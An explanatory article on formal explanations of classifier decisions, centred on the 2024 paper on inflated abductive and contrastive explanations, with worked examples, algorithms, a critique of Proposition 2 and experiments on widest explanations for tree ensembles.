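# Inflated explanations of classifier decisions (Izza, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, AAAI 2024)

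## Abductive explanations and why single feature values say too little

An inflated explanation explains one decision of a machine-learning classifier. It lists features that together settle the decision and gives a range or set of values for each. The decision provably stays the same as long as every listed feature keeps to its given values. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza et al., 2024) defines these explanations and gives algorithms that compute them from an older kind, which fixes every listed feature at one exact value. The paper is by Yacine Izza of the National University of Singapore, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey of Monash University, and Joao Marques-Silva, then at the French research centre CNRS.

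A classifier takes a list of feature values (an applicant's age, income and so on) and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "good risk" and "bad risk". Many widely used classifiers combine hundreds of decision trees or thousands of artificial neurons, and nobody can tell by inspecting them why they put an applicant in a particular class. Research on explainable AI tries to find the reason, and formal explanation is the branch that requires a proof of it.

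### Proof and sampling

The proof starts by translating the trained model into a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) did this in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, with neural networks as their test case, and extended the method to boosted trees a year later. In a boosted-tree classifier, many small decision trees each add a number to the score of some class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest total. Every path through a tree becomes one constraint. In their toy model of animal species, one tree's two paths become "if the animal has a tail, this tree contributes −0.0547" and "if it has no tail, this tree contributes 0.0079".

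Testing an explanation then means adding two further constraints, one that fixes the feature values in the explanation and one that requires the prediction to be some other class. A program called a solver decides whether any assignment of values satisfies all the constraints at once. If none does, the explanation holds for every possible input; otherwise, the solver returns a satisfying assignment as a counterexample. Each such call to the solver is a sufficiency check. For the tree ensembles in the 2024 paper, the solver is a SAT solver, which works on formulas built from true-or-false variables.

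The best-known explanation tools give no such proof. LIME perturbs the input, records how the predictions change, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value, a game-theoretic measure of the feature's average contribution to the output. This score does not measure sufficiency and can conflict with it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a three-feature model and an instance whose prediction depends only on the first feature, yet the SHAP formula scores that feature 0 and an irrelevant one −0.5. Anchors comes closest in form because it outputs a rule. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs that satisfy the rule must receive the same prediction, for some tolerance δ. The forerunner of Anchors in *Nothing Else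 Matters* (2016) aimed for about 95%.

A solver can check whether an Anchors rule always holds, rather than just most of the time. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for their boosted trees in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. For a pit viper, Anchors had produced the rule that an animal with no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins is a reptile. A toad in the same data also fits this description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. On five larger data sets about income, loans, credit and reoffending, the share of Anchors rules with a counterexample ranged from 3% to 99.7%, and was above 80% on four of them. LIME's explanations failed in 24% to 94% of cases.

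The solver refutes a rule if even one conceivable input contradicts it, however odd, so these figures aren't the error rate that a bank would see. Anchors was designed only to find rules that hold with high probability. A rule that fails the check can't serve as a guarantee, but it can still be right for 95% of real applicants.

The gap also appears in neural networks, even under a milder test. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) let the free pixels of an image vary only within a bounded distance of the original. Anchors still found a sufficient set of pixels in only 25% of cases for handwritten digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small photographs. The paper's own method proves that each explanation is sufficient, so its explanations were sufficient every time, but it is much slower. Anchors took between 0.14 and 1.17 seconds per image on average, while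 even the accelerated version of the verified method took two minutes for a digit and nearly three hours for a traffic sign.

### "Why" and "why not"

The features are numbered 1 to m, and each feature i takes values from a domain Dᵢ. An instance consists of a value for every feature, v = (v₁, …, vₘ), and the class c that the classifier κ predicts for v.

An abductive explanation, or AXp, answers the question why the classifier predicted c. It is a set W of features which, fixed at the instance's values, guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are:

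for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in W, then κ(x) = c.

W must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. Without this condition, the set of all features would always qualify as an explanation, even though it explains nothing.

A contrastive explanation, or CXp, answers the question why the classifier did not predict something else. It is a set Y of features which can change the prediction while all other features keep the instance's values:

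for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Here too no smaller part of Y may suffice.

Suppose we fix any set of features at the instance's values and let the rest vary. If the prediction cannot change, the fixed features include an AXp; otherwise, the free features include a CXp. Every AXp must therefore share at least one feature with every CXp, because otherwise the prediction could change while all the AXp's features stayed fixed. In fact, each AXp is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, meaning that it shares a feature with every CXp and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. Likewise, each CXp is a minimal hitting set of the AXps.

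### Freeing one feature at a time

A simple loop finds an AXp. It starts with all features fixed at the instance's values, which is trivially sufficient. It then frees each feature in turn, allowing it to take any value in its domain, and runs the sufficiency check. If the prediction still cannot change, the feature stays free. If the solver finds a counterexample, the loop fixes the feature again. The features that remain fixed at the end form an AXp.

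A single pass is enough, so an instance with m features requires m sufficiency checks. A feature that fails the check once cannot become removable later, because more features are free later in the loop, which only adds ways to change the prediction. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) point this out for their graph classifiers in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, but it holds generally. For small neural networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as features, Ignatiev and colleagues needed about 53 seconds on average in 2018.

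The loop does not guarantee the AXp with the fewest features, which is much harder to find; in the digit experiment, no run found one within an hour. When an instance has several AXps, the order in which the loop visits the features determines which one it returns. In the digit experiment, going through the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right freed the upper part of the image and left an explanation made up of the lower part. This explanation was logically correct but, according to the 2018 paper, gave no reasonable hint as to why the network classified the image as a 1 or a 3. Other orders, such as visiting the pixels far from the centre first, gave different explanations for the same images.

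### A student with a B

The running example of the 2024 paper is a small classifier that grades students. It comes from Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*. There are four features, each a mark from 0 to 10: the quiz Q, the exam X, the homework H and an optional research project R. The classifier computes a score

S = max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R)

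and turns it into a grade: A from 9, B from 7, C from 5, D from 4, E from 2, and F below that. A good project can thus replace the coursework entirely.

This classifier is monotonic, meaning that a higher mark never lowers the grade, so the sufficiency check needs no solver, only two grades. One is computed with all free features at 0 and the other with all free features at 10. If the two agree, every input in between gets the same grade.

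A student with (Q, X, H, R) = (5, 10, 5, 8) scores 1.5 + 6 + 0.5 = 8 on coursework and 8 on the project, and the grade is B. The loop runs as follows.

| Feature to free | Lowest input (Q, X, H, R) | Grade | Highest input (Q, X, H, R) | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | (0, 10, 5, 8) | B | (10, 10, 5, 8) | A | Q stays fixed |
| X | (5, 0, 5, 8) | B | (5, 10, 5, 8) | B | X becomes free |
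| H | (5, 0, 0, 8) | B | (5, 10, 10, 8) | B | H becomes free |
| R | (5, 0, 0, 0) | F | (5, 10, 10, 10) | A | R stays fixed |

The AXp is {Q, R}, which corresponds to the rule that if Q = 5 and R = 8, the grade is B. With those two marks fixed, the coursework can reach at most 1.5 + 6 + 1 = 8.5, and the project keeps the score from falling below 8.

Izza and colleagues add in passing that a different order of the features would give a different AXp, but that is wrong for this student. Freeing Q alone lets the score rise to 9.5, and freeing R alone lets it rise to 10, so changing either one can turn the B into an A. {Q} and {R} are therefore both CXps, and every AXp must contain both features. Since Q and R together suffice for the B, {Q, R} is the only AXp. Marques-Silva and colleagues stated the point correctly in 2021, when they limited it to settings with more than one AXp. A student with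 10 in everything has more than one, because the A follows from R = 10 alone and also from Q = 10 and X = 10 together.

### The trouble with exact values

The rule for the B student is true, and it shows that this student's exam and homework marks make no difference once the quiz and project marks are fixed. But it does not show whether the quiz mark had to be exactly 5. The rule does not cover a classmate with 4 in the quiz and 8 in the project, who is also certain to get a B whatever the other two marks are.

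The rule's guarantee is as strong as a guarantee can be, but it applies to almost nobody except the student it came from. If all marks are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the rule covers 121 of the 11⁴ = 14,641 possible mark sheets, or less than 1%. If a mark can be any real number between 0 and 10, the share is zero, because there is no chance that another student has exactly the same quiz and project marks.

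Izza and colleagues argue that saying a patient's height is between 1.75 m and 1.84 m gives more insight than saying it is 1.825 m. A doctor given only the exact height cannot tell whether the millimetres matter. Likewise, an explanation that requires a car to be blue is less useful than one that allows red, blue, green or silver and excludes black and white. A reader can relate the wider explanation to several cases and see which values fall outside it. The argument rests on examples like these, not on tests with readers, but the loss of information is clear enough from the logic.

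The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues gives an even simpler example. Their model takes two whole numbers and outputs 1 unless both are zero or less. For the input (3, 2), one AXp consists of the first number alone, which gives the rule "if the first number is 3, the output is 1". Any positive first number would give the same output, but someone who sees only the rule can't tell that.

The defect affects some features more than others. A yes-or-no feature in an AXp cannot be given a wider set of values, because if it could take either value without breaking the guarantee, it would not be in the AXp. The more values a domain has, the smaller the share of it that an exact value covers, and for real-valued measurements such as height, income or blood pressure that share is close to zero. These features therefore benefit most from replacing xᵢ = vᵢ with xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ, where Eᵢ is a set of values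 that contains vᵢ and is as large as the guarantee allows.

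## What an inflated explanation is and how it is computed

An inflated abductive explanation, or iAXp, keeps the features of an AXp and gives each of them more room. As Izza and colleagues define it, it consists of an AXp W and, for each feature j in W, a set Eⱼ of permitted values. Eⱼ always includes the instance's own value vⱼ, and together the sets guarantee the prediction:

for every input x: if xⱼ ∈ Eⱼ for all j in W, then κ(x) = c.

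If every Eⱼ contained only the value vⱼ, this guarantee would be the same as the AXp's. A second condition therefore requires each Eⱼ to be maximal, meaning that adding any more values to it, with the other sets unchanged, would break the guarantee.

At one point, Izza and colleagues give a quiz range of 3.4 to 6.6 for the B student from the previous section, whose marks are (Q, X, H, R) = (5, 10, 5, 8). Together with a project mark between 7 and 8.8, that range guarantees a B. But a quiz mark of 0 would guarantee it too, so the range isn't maximal. The condition therefore rules it out, and the figure must be a slip.

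The maximality condition applies to each set separately, so a quite different choice of sets may cover far more inputs than a given maximal explanation.

### Adding categories one by one

The algorithm starts from an AXp and goes through its features in some order. For a categorical feature, such as colour, Eⱼ starts as {vⱼ}. The algorithm then adds the other values of the domain one at a time and runs the sufficiency check after each addition, with every other feature of the AXp restricted to its current set. It keeps the value if the guarantee still holds and removes it if the solver finds a counterexample.

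The paper's example is a decision list, a sequence of if-then rules in which the first one that applies determines the class. It sorts drivers into class 1 (an accident risk) and class 0 (no risk) by age group and car colour. Every adult goes into class 0. Juniors (young adults) and seniors go into class 1 if their car is red, blue, green or black, and into class 0 if it is silver or white.

A junior with a red car is in class 1, and the AXp contains both features. The algorithm begins with age. Adding "adult" fails, since adults are never in class 1, and adding "senior" succeeds. For colour, blue and green pass, silver fails, black passes and white fails. The result is the rule

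if age ∈ {junior, senior} and colour ∈ {red, blue, green, black}, then the class is 1.

The exact-value rule covers one of the 18 possible combinations of age and colour. The new rule covers eight, which happen to be all the combinations that the classifier puts in class 1.

As in the search for an AXp, a single pass is enough because later steps only enlarge the sets, so a rejected value would fail again. Silver fails because of the junior with a silver car, who remains a counterexample after black cars are allowed. At the end, every excluded value still has a counterexample, so the sets are maximal.

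For the same reason, a yes-or-no feature keeps its exact value even when the sets for other features are widened. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Izza and colleagues list three data sets (mofn-3-7-10, threeOf9 and xd6) on which no feature gained any values. All three have only yes-or-no features.

### Pushing out the ends of a range

A numeric feature may have infinitely many values, so the algorithm can't try them all. It starts from the single-point range [vⱼ, vⱼ] and moves the two ends outward. It first checks whether the upper end can jump straight to the top of the domain. If not, it raises the end in fixed steps of δ, checking after each one, and goes back one step when a check fails. It then does the same downwards for the lower end. At least one of the two jumps must fail, because the feature belongs to the AXp.

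For the B student, the AXp is {Q, R}, and the paper uses δ = 0.2. The exam and homework scores can take any value, so the coursework score can be as high as 0.3Q + 7.

- **Q upwards:** At Q = 10 the score could reach 10, which is an A, so the jump fails. The steps from 5.2 to 6.6 all pass, since 6.6 allows at most 8.98. At 6.8 the score could reach 9.04, so the upper end stays at 6.6.
- **Q downwards:** The jump to 0 succeeds, because the project mark of 8 secures the B by itself.
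- **R upwards:** The coursework can no longer reach 9, so only the project could produce an A. The steps pass up to 8.8 and fail at 9.
- **R downwards:** The coursework could be worth nothing, so the project alone has to supply the B. The steps pass down to 7 and fail at 6.8.

The inflated explanation is therefore the rule

if Q ∈ [0, 6.6] and R ∈ [7, 8.8], then the grade is B.

If all marks are whole numbers, this rule covers 1,694 of the 14,641 possible mark sheets, or about 12%, compared with 121 for the exact-value rule. Unlike the exact-value rule, it also shows that the quiz mark did not have to be close to 5, as long as it was not much higher.

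The true limits are slightly wider: the guarantee holds for any quiz mark below 6.67 and any project mark below 9, so the rule needlessly excludes a student with 8.9 in the project. Everything inside the rule's range still has the guarantee, and each end of the range falls short of the true limit by at most δ.

A smaller δ gives a tighter result but needs more checks. With δ = 0.01, the upper end of Q alone would take 167 checks, which binary search reduces to nine. Extending a range that fails the check cannot make it pass, so the algorithm can test the midpoint between the last value known to pass and the first known to fail, halving the gap each time. Izza and colleagues also suggest using a coarse step first and a fine one afterwards. For a feature without an upper limit, such as income, they suggest an exponential search for a value that fails, followed by binary search.

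The solver can also find the limit directly. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) presents Onestep, a method that computes the smallest value above vⱼ at which the prediction can change and places the upper end of the range just below it. Onestep needs one optimization call for each end of each range. The paper applies it to linear support vector machines and small neural networks, whose constraints suit this kind of solver.

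However the algorithm finds the ends, it returns one unbroken range around the instance's value. For the grading classifier, this range includes all the marks that keep a student at B, because higher marks never lower the grade and so those marks always lie side by side. With other classifiers, the range can leave out values that give the same decision. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm when a patient's temperature is below 36 °C or above 38 °C. For a reading of 39 °C, the search finds the range above 38 °C but never reaches the one below 36 °C, because the temperatures in between cause no alarm. The result is a maximal range but not the maximal set that the definition requires.

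### Cutting the domain for tree ensembles

Decision trees avoid both the rounding and the problem with gaps. A tree only compares a numeric feature with certain thresholds, so it treats two values alike if no threshold lies between them. Izza and colleagues collect a feature's thresholds from all the trees in the ensemble and cut its domain at those points. A feature with k thresholds then has k + 1 intervals, which the algorithm treats like categories. The limits it finds are exact, and it can also add an interval that doesn't touch the one containing the instance's value.

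*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) gives a small tree that illustrates this. The tree tests age at 18 and 40 and body mass index (BMI) at 25, 27 and 30, and it predicts yes for a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28. The AXp contains both features, with age in the interval from 40 up and BMI in the interval from 27 to 30. If the algorithm widens age first, it can add the interval from 18 to 40, and then for BMI only the interval from 30 up. The explanation becomes "age at least 18 and BMI at least 27".

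### The cost in solver calls

Inflating an AXp uses the same kind of sufficiency check that produced it, with sets in place of exact values, but requires more checks. A categorical feature with d possible values requires d − 1 checks, and a numeric feature in a tree ensemble requires one per threshold. With the step-by-step search, the number of checks is roughly the distance the two ends move divided by δ. With binary search, it grows only with the logarithm of that ratio.

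In the two worked examples, computing the driver's AXp takes two checks and inflating it takes seven more. Computing the student's AXp takes four checks, and inflating it at δ = 0.2 takes another 24. Inflation needs several times as many checks as the AXp in both examples, and the ratio is much higher when features have hundreds of thresholds. The total still grows only in proportion to the size of the domains, because the algorithm never reconsiders an earlier choice.

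### The order of the features

The result can depend on the order in which features are widened, because the algorithm never goes back to a feature it has already widened. It widens each feature as far as possible, which can leave less room to widen the later ones. In Ji and Darwiche's tree, widening BMI before age leads to "age at least 40 and BMI at least 25" instead. Neither rule contains the other, and both are maximal.

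The B student's explanation is the same in either order, but the order matters for a student with 8 in the quiz, exam and homework and no project, (8, 8, 8, 0), whose score is 8 and grade is B. Changing the quiz, the exam or the project alone can change this grade. Changing the homework alone can only move the score between 7.2 and 8.2, which is still a B. The only AXp is therefore {Q, X, R}.

Suppose the algorithm widens Q first, and ignore the rounding by δ. With an exam mark of 8 and no homework points, the score is 0.3Q + 4.8, which stays at 7 or more as long as Q is at least 7.33. With full homework points, even Q = 10 gives only 8.8, so Q gets the range from 7.33 to 10. The range for X must then be valid for all of these quiz marks, so X can't drop below 8, the limit when Q = 7.33, and must stay below 8.33, the limit when Q = 10.

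If X is expanded first, its range becomes 7.67 to 9.33, and Q then has to stay at exactly 8. The table gives both results and, in its last row, a third run that starts from all four features. A round bracket means that the range excludes that end point.

| Start and order | Q | X | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXp; Q, X, R | [7.33, 10] | [8, 8.33) | free | [0, 9) |
| AXp; X, Q, R | exactly 8 | [7.67, 9.33) | free | [0, 9) |
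| All features; Q, X, H, R | [4.67, 10] | [8, 8.67) | exactly 8 | [0, 9) |

The second row meets the definition of an inflated explanation, but it still requires an exact quiz mark, which is the kind of restriction inflation was meant to remove. Rocha Filho and colleagues observe the same effect in their own method, where wide ranges for some features can leave others with a very small range or none.

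The third row tests a remark by Izza and colleagues. They start from an AXp to save time, but they add that the algorithm could equally well start from the full set of features, with every value fixed. Features whose sets grew to the whole domain would then drop out, and the rest would form an AXp. For this student, the remaining features don't form an AXp. While homework is fixed at 8, the quiz mark can fall to 4.67 and the student still gets a B. Homework then can't fall below 8, because with 4.67 in the quiz and 8 in the exam, a lower homework mark means a C. It can't rise above 8 either. So H stays in the explanation, although {Q, X, R} is sufficient without it.

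The remark is therefore false in general. An AXp is minimal when its features have exact values, but this run checks whether H can be dropped after the other features' sets of allowed values have been widened as far as possible. Computing the AXp first saves time and also keeps redundant features out of the explanation.

### Earlier explanations with ranges

Anchors was already producing explanations with ranges before 2024. Rocha Filho and colleagues give an example from the Iris data, a standard collection of flower measurements. For a flower with a sepal width of 1.8 cm and a petal length of 3.7 cm, Anchors might return the rule "if sepal width is at most 3.0 and petal length is above 1.5, the species is versicolor". This looks like an inflated explanation, but it doesn't guarantee the prediction. Most flowers of another species, virginica, also fit the rule, so a reasonably accurate classifier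 would often predict virginica for flowers that fit it.

The ranges given by a decision tree do guarantee the prediction. Each input follows one path from the root to a leaf, and the tests on that path restrict each feature to a set of values. Any input whose values stay within those sets gets the same prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, drop the features whose tests are not needed for the prediction and keep the path's sets for the others. In one of their examples, a tree trained on reoffending data predicts yes for a person aged 25 with two prior offences. The explanation from its path is "two or three priors and age at most 25". They note that any number of priors from two up to the maximum of 38 would also suffice, but they leave that extension, which inflation performs, to future work.

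Path explanations also depend on the tree's structure, because two trees can compute the same function through different paths. Ji and Darwiche give a tree with three binary features and an instance that has two AXps, one of which doesn't appear on any path.

Ji and Darwiche's general sufficient reason comes much closer to the 2024 definition. It is a list of features, each with a set of values that includes the instance's own, and it must meet two conditions. First, the list must guarantee the prediction, and no set can grow without losing that guarantee. Second, no other list that meets the first condition may use a proper subset of its features.

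For features with finitely many values, the two definitions describe the same explanations. An iAXp meets the first condition of a general sufficient reason because none of its sets can grow. It also meets the second, because if a list with fewer features guaranteed the prediction, fixing those features to the instance's values would guarantee it too, and W would not have been an AXp. Conversely, Ji and Darwiche prove that replacing the sets of a general sufficient reason with the instance's values always leaves an AXp. Their work already contained the definition, though Izza and colleagues cite it only as one of several initial approaches.

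The second condition excludes the superfluous homework mark. The third row of the table satisfies the first condition but not the second. Ji and Darwiche point out that an earlier proposal by Choi and colleagues had only the first condition. In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) shows the consequence with a medical example, where such an explanation includes a patient's weight although diabetes and blood type already determine the decision.

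Ji and Darwiche also give the best example of the information that the sets add. They describe two classifiers for susceptibility to a disease and a patient, Susan, who is over 55, overweight and has blood type A. Both classify her as susceptible, and her AXps, which use exact values, are the same for both: age with blood type, and age with weight. But the sets show that the first classifier allows blood type A or B, while the second allows A or O, and also allows normal weight as well as overweight.

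Izza and colleagues mainly add a way to compute such explanations for large models. Ji and Darwiche start from a decision graph, which is like a decision tree except that branches can merge. They derive a formula from it that they call the general reason. An input satisfies this formula if it belongs to the predicted class and stays in that class no matter which of its features are reset to the instance's values. Their algorithm then extracts all general sufficient reasons at once, so the order of features can't bias the result. But it has to repeatedly combine lists of partial explanations, which can grow very quickly. Other models, such as random forests, must first be translated into a suitable graph, and Ji and Darwiche report no experiments. Izza and colleagues compute only one explanation at a time, which a solver can check directly on an ensemble of 100 trees.

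Both definitions can exclude a rule that covers more inputs, as another of Ji and Darwiche's examples shows. Let X, Y and Z each take the values 1, 2 and 3. The classifier predicts yes if X and Y are both 1, and also if Z is 1 and neither X nor Y is 3. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the only AXp is {X, Y}, and neither value can be widened, so the inflated explanation is still "X = 1 and Y = 1", which covers three of the 27 inputs. The rule "X and Y are each 1 or 2, and Z = 1" is just as certain and covers four, but it does not qualify because it uses one more feature.

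## Inflated contrastive explanations and the search for the widest explanation

The inflated explanation for the B student gives the marks that guarantee a B. A student who would rather have an A needs a contrastive explanation (CXp). This student's CXps are {Q} and {R}, but a CXp only lists features, so {Q} doesn't show which quiz marks would give an A. Izza and colleagues therefore inflate CXps too, and try to extend the link between the two kinds of explanation to their inflated versions.

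### How AXps and CXps determine each other

That link is the hitting-set duality from the first section. The student with 10 in everything has the AXps {R} and {Q, X}. To lose the A, the student must change at least one feature in each AXp, which means changing R and either Q or X. The CXps are therefore {Q, R} and {X, R}. The duality also works in the other direction, since the only minimal sets that share a feature with both CXps are {R} and {Q, X}. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives a list of three rules with the same pattern.

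In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the duality always holds. They treat each feature value of the instance as a constraint and add the constraint that the prediction is not c, which makes the whole set contradictory. An AXp is a minimal set of feature values that still contradicts the added constraint, and a CXp is a minimal set of feature values whose removal ends the contradiction. Raymond Reiter had shown in the 1980s, in work on diagnosing faulty systems, that the members of each such collection are always the minimal hitting sets of the other. The result let researchers reuse existing algorithms for contradictory formulas and gave them the first method for listing all the AXps of an instance.

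### Two ways to inflate a CXp

The 2024 paper's plain version widens the features that a CXp holds fixed. Each feature j outside the CXp Y gets a set Eⱼ that includes the instance's value, and the condition becomes:

for some input x: xⱼ ∈ Eⱼ for all j outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

The duality still holds, because the feature sets are the same as before. But Izza and colleagues point out that an inflated CXp is a weaker statement than an ordinary one. The ordinary CXp {Q} means that a better quiz mark is enough for an A while the other marks stay as they are. If we widen homework to the whole range from 0 to 10, it only means that a better quiz mark together with some homework mark would be enough. Any input in a region is also in every wider region that contains it, so all the sets can grow to their full domains, and the CXp then means only that some mark sheet does not get a B.

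The stronger version keeps the fixed features at their exact values and narrows the features that change. Each feature j in Y gets a set Gⱼ of values to move to:

for some input x: xⱼ = vⱼ for all j outside Y, xⱼ ∈ Gⱼ for all j in Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

From here on, "inflated contrastive explanation" (iCXp) refers to this version. The algorithm now runs in the opposite direction, starting with the full domain and removing values. Izza and colleagues also assume that Gⱼ excludes the instance's own value.

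The words "for some input" are also a problem here, because a single input with a different prediction satisfies the condition. The algorithm could therefore keep removing values until only a quiz mark of exactly 10 was left, which is the kind of exact value that inflation was supposed to replace. A set that includes many useless values also satisfies the condition.

### Proposition 2 and the gap in its proof

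Proposition 2 of the 2024 paper extends the duality to the value sets. For any iAXp and any iCXp of the same instance, the value sets are disjoint on at least one feature j, so Gⱼ ∩ Eⱼ = ∅. That feature must belong to both explanations. If a feature is not in the AXp, Eⱼ is its whole domain, which overlaps any Gⱼ. If it is not in the CXp, Gⱼ contains only the instance's own value, which Eⱼ always includes.

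The proof is by contradiction. If the sets overlapped on every feature, some input would lie in both regions. The iAXp guarantees that this input gets class c. The proof then assumes that the iCXp gives it a different class, but the definition only requires that *some* input in the iCXp's region has a different class, and that input need not be the shared one.

An example in the follow-up paper, *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025), provides a counterexample based on this gap. A classifier predicts a high risk of a disease if a person is at least 60 years old and weighs at least 80 kg. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the iAXp is "age from 60 to 80 and weight from 80 to 150", and one CXp is age alone.

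Let the iCXp's set of ages be [20, 65), which includes 20 but not 65. This set excludes the patient's age and contains ages, such as 30, that lead to a low risk, so it meets the definition. But it shares the ages from 60 up to 65 with the iAXp, and the weights also overlap because the iCXp keeps the patient's 85 kg. A person aged 62 who weighs 85 kg lies in both regions and is at high risk, so Proposition 2 is false as stated. If the set is [20, 60) instead, every age in it leads to a low risk and the overlap disappears.

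The 2025 paper repeats the proposition but adds a remark that supplies the missing condition. According to Remark 1, the duality assumes that both explanations are inflated "in the most sensible way, with no redundancy involved", hence the requirement that the sets be disjoint. This rules out [20, 65). It also makes the proposition's conclusion one of its assumptions, and the paper does not define "sensible" any further. (The paper itself prints the wider set as [20, 65], which includes the patient's own age and so breaks its own definition.)

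An iCXp may still not be useful as advice even if its sets don't overlap those of the iAXps. The 2024 paper describes how to build iCXps from the complete set of iAXps by picking a feature from each iAXp and taking the values that its set leaves out. The B student has only one iAXp, which without rounding is "Q below 6.67 and R from 7 to below 9". Picking Q gives an iCXp with quiz marks from 6.67 to 10, which meets the definition and doesn't overlap the iAXp. But if the student follows it by raising the quiz mark from 5 to 7, the score is 2.1 + 6 + 0.5 = 8.6, which is still a B. With this student's other marks, an A requires a quiz mark of at least 8.33. The iAXp stops at 6.67 because it has to hold for every homework mark, whereas the iCXp keeps this student's homework mark at 5.

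A cleaner repair is to replace "for some input" with "for every input" in the definition of an iCXp. The proof then works, because an input in both regions would have to be both in class c and outside it. The patient's age range becomes [20, 60), and the student's range of quiz marks becomes 8.33 to 10.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines explanations that guarantee a changed prediction, whereas a CXp only makes one possible. The method first finds a CXp and an input, called the witness, that shows the change. It then finds an AXp of the witness that contains all the changed features. The other features in that AXp must keep their values, and features outside it can vary freely.

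Suppose the witness for the B student has a quiz mark of 10. Quiz and exam are then worth 3 + 6 = 9 by themselves, so the advice is "raise the quiz mark to 10 and keep the exam at 10, and the grade is an A whatever the homework and project marks are". If the witness has a quiz mark of 9, homework has to stay fixed too. Ignatiev and colleagues note that witnesses close to the boundary between classes can lengthen the list of fixed features, and they offer an optional step that looks for a better witness.

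They tested the method on 3,755 predictions by boosted trees. It took 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 0.8 seconds for a CXp alone, and each explanation changed about two features and held about eight others fixed. These explanations still use exact values, but inflating the AXp of the witness would turn those values into ranges. For the witness with 9 in the quiz, widening the quiz value first gives "quiz at least 8.33, exam 10 and homework at least 5", which guarantees an A.

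### Searching for the widest explanation

The duality also helps in choosing among iAXps. An instance can have many, and the one the ordinary algorithm finds depends on the order of the features, however narrow it is. Izza and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that finding the best one would be harder. A year later, with Sasha Rubin of the University of Sydney as a fifth author, they presented an algorithm for tree ensembles that looks for the iAXp with the largest coverage (the maximum inflated explanation, or Max-iAXp). They argue that people usually want a single explanation, and that the most broadly applicable one is the most likely to seem sensible.

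To measure coverage, they take the share s(Eᵢ) of each feature's domain that the explanation allows, and add up the logarithms:

coverage score = log s(E₁) + log s(E₂) + … + log s(Eₘ).

Multiplying the shares gives the proportion of the input space that the explanation covers. In the disease example, the iAXp allows a third of the age range and 70% of the weight range, which comes to 23%. The logarithms turn this product into the sum the optimizer needs, without changing which explanation is largest. A feature that can take any value adds log 1 = 0.

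This measure gives every possible input equal weight, including combinations of values that no real person has. The paper also offers a version that uses the share of the training data within each range. But this version still multiplies the shares feature by feature, as if the features were independent, so a region can score highly even if it contains hardly anyone in the data.

The algorithm uses two solvers and repeats three steps:

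1. The first solver proposes the largest region that contains the instance and has not yet been ruled out.
2. The second solver looks for a counterexample, an input in this region with a different prediction.
3. If there is one, the algorithm rules out every region that contains it and returns to step 1. If there is none, the proposed region is the answer.

The paper illustrates this with a forest of three trees that classifies Iris flowers. The flower to explain has a petal width of 0.2 cm, and two of the three trees vote for the species setosa. The first proposal is always the whole input space, because the first solver starts with no information about the classifier. The second solver might then return the same flower with a petal width of 0.8 cm, which the forest classifies as versicolor. The trees' lowest threshold for petal width is 0.75, so the range for petal width must now end there.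 The next proposal is "petal width below 0.75", with everything else free. Two of the trees vote for setosa whenever this holds, so there is no counterexample and the search ends after two rounds. If petal widths run from 0 to 3 cm, as the paper assumes, the explanation covers a quarter of the input space.

The first proposal to pass the check is also the largest possible. The algorithm rules out only regions that contain a real counterexample, so every valid region remains available. If a larger valid region existed, the first solver would have proposed it earlier. The gap in Proposition 2 does not affect this result, because the trees give the same prediction for all inputs between the same thresholds, so every input in a blocked cell has a different prediction from the instance being explained.

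The algorithm may not return the largest iAXp, for two reasons. Its first solver considers only unbroken ranges, so it misses wider explanations whose ranges have gaps. The result may also not be an iAXp, although the paper states that it is. The previous section ended with an example from Ji and Darwiche in which the only iAXp covers three of 27 inputs, while a rule with one more feature covers four. The algorithm would return the rule that covers four, since it maximizes coverage and never checks whether the features form an AXp. That rule is just as certain, but it isn't a Max-iAXp as the paper defines it.

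The search can also take a very long time. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features and the number of intervals per feature, and each round requires solving an optimization problem. Ordinary inflation needs only one check per threshold.

### How much wider, and at what price

The experiment used 12 data sets with only numerical features. For each one, Izza and colleagues trained a random forest and explained 25 instances, with a limit of 15 minutes per instance. The table shows the averages for six of the data sets. The times are for the fastest variant, in which an integer-programming solver generates the proposals.

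| Data set | Features | Coverage of iAXp | Coverage of widest explanation | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| appendicitis | 7 | 5.30% | 18.44% | 62.7 | 97.2 |
| banknote | 4 | 11.84% | 24.11% | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| bupa | 6 | 0.39% | 4.20% | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 1.51% | 3.49% | 140.7 | 196.1 |
| car | 6 | 52.42% | 53.61% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
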